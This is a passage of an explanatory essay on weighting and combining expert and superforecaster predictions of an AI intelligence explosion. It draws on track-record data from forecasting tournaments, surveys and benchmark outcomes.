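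Experts could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's method also scores how informative the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight. Even if the second expert's ranges were twice as informative as the first's, the first would still have about 80 times as much weight. The organisers use these weights to average the experts' probabilities on the real questions.

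This could matter a lot in practice, because several experiments have found experts to be poorly calibrated, as Satopää and colleagues note. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an obstacle to modeling AI risk.

The method needs test questions that resemble the real one. For an intelligence explosion, organisers could ask about benchmark scores, the length of tasks AI can complete, and company revenues next year. These outcomes tend to move together, so a single surprise, such as an unusually good model, could make a dozen of an expert's answers wrong, and the test would count each as a separate mistake. A good score would show skill at predicting next year's AI, but the real question also depends on what happens after AI systems take over the research.

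### What do the track records show?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the largest set of scored forecasts by people who also forecast the distant future. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary, gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters had assigned to what AI then achieved.

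| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more, which is some reason to give the experts more weight on an intelligence explosion. The experts gave these four outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If we start with equal trust in both groups and treat the four outcomes as one surprise, the experts get about 72% of the weight. Applying these weights to the two medians in METR's pilot raises the combined forecast from 14% to about 17%. If we treat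 the outcomes as four independent surprises, the experts get almost all the weight, and the forecast is close to 20%. The first treatment is more realistic, because much the same improvement in language models lay behind all four.

Even the move to 17% may give the experts too much weight. Across all 38 questions, the accuracy of the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. The experts also overestimated some other technologies. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

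Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not clearly beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Individuals beat neither that rule nor one that assumes no change. A no-change rule would give an intelligence explosion a probability of zero, and that forecast would be right until one happened.

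LEAP, the institute's newer panel, has made similar mistakes. Its median expert expected the best 2026 score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14%, but a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it looks because, as a reader commenting under the institute's report points out, the four best earlier models had each solved one of the 15 problems, but not all the same one. Together they had solved three, and the new model raised that total to at least five.

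The panel was also slow to expect AI to complete longer tasks. In spring 2026 the median expert expected METR's task length at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still running. More than 80% of the expected increase had therefore happened with more than seven months of the year left.

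People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
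|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

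The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, within 13 points on two more, and further off on Cybench. Based on forecasters' written explanations, Epoch AI guesses that some hadn't extended the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

Among the questions that mattered, the revenue forecast was the furthest off. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date. Even from the right figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19 billion.

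They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. These were the questions most like a forecast that a company will report reaching a threshold for AI self-improvement, but three answers are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

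*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, predicted too much progress, whereas general panels have tended to expect too little. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario against events, it found that progress had been slower than described. A scenario describes one possible path, so a slower year doesn't refute the AI Futures Project's probabilities, and by late 2026 the group again thought that full automation might come in 2027. The AI Digest's respondents came closest on benchmarks. Their combined forecast was the median of their individual medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, which is a reason to include a wide range of forecasters.

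### Does skill on short questions predict skill on this one?

There is little sign so far that forecasters' accuracy is related to their views about the long run. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold noticeably different long-run views from the least accurate quarter.

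The AI Digest survey had a similar result. People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher forecasts on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect HLMI to take decades if they think benchmarks measure the wrong things.

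These results show that good short-range forecasters disagree about long-range questions, so choosing the best of them doesn't settle the disagreement. The results don't show that accuracy is useless for those questions.

Few people have scored forecasts made many years ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, have studied predictions made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. There is limited evidence that their advantage extends to technical subjects such as AI, to long horizons, or to unprecedented events. Forecasting an intelligence explosion by a given year can involve all three.

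The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and will include one about AGI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he has, the outcome will favour the experts by nine to one. Both groups think it far more likely that he won't have done so, and that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91), which is almost no evidence about which group to trust.

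Repeating the question every year would do little to show which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an intelligence explosion a 3% chance each year and another gives it 1%. Each year without one favours the second by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02, so it would take about 113 such years to favour her by ten to one. Asking many differently worded questions about the same explosion wouldn't help much either, because a single event would settle most of them at once. If an explosion does come, it may change the world so much that nobody can use the result to choose forecasters for a second.

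Forecasters can still earn a record on the steps that lead up to an explosion, such as longer tasks, automated coding and faster research. It therefore makes sense to forecast the date of full automation separately from what happens afterwards. People with good records on those steps should count for more in forecasting the date. Nobody has a record on what happens afterwards, so the weights there should stay nearly equal, except that people with relevant private evidence should count for more.

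For example, suppose forecasters with good records give a 50% chance of full automation by some date, and the rest give 20%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 35%, while giving three quarters of the weight to the first group gives 42.5%. If everyone's average chance of an explosion soon after automation is 35%, and we treat that chance as independent of when automation happens, the heavier weighting raises the combined forecast from about 12% to 15%. Replacing the 35% chance of an explosion with 60%, while keeping the heavier weighting, would raise the forecast further, to above 25%. In this example, weighting by track record matters less than the disagreement about what follows automation.
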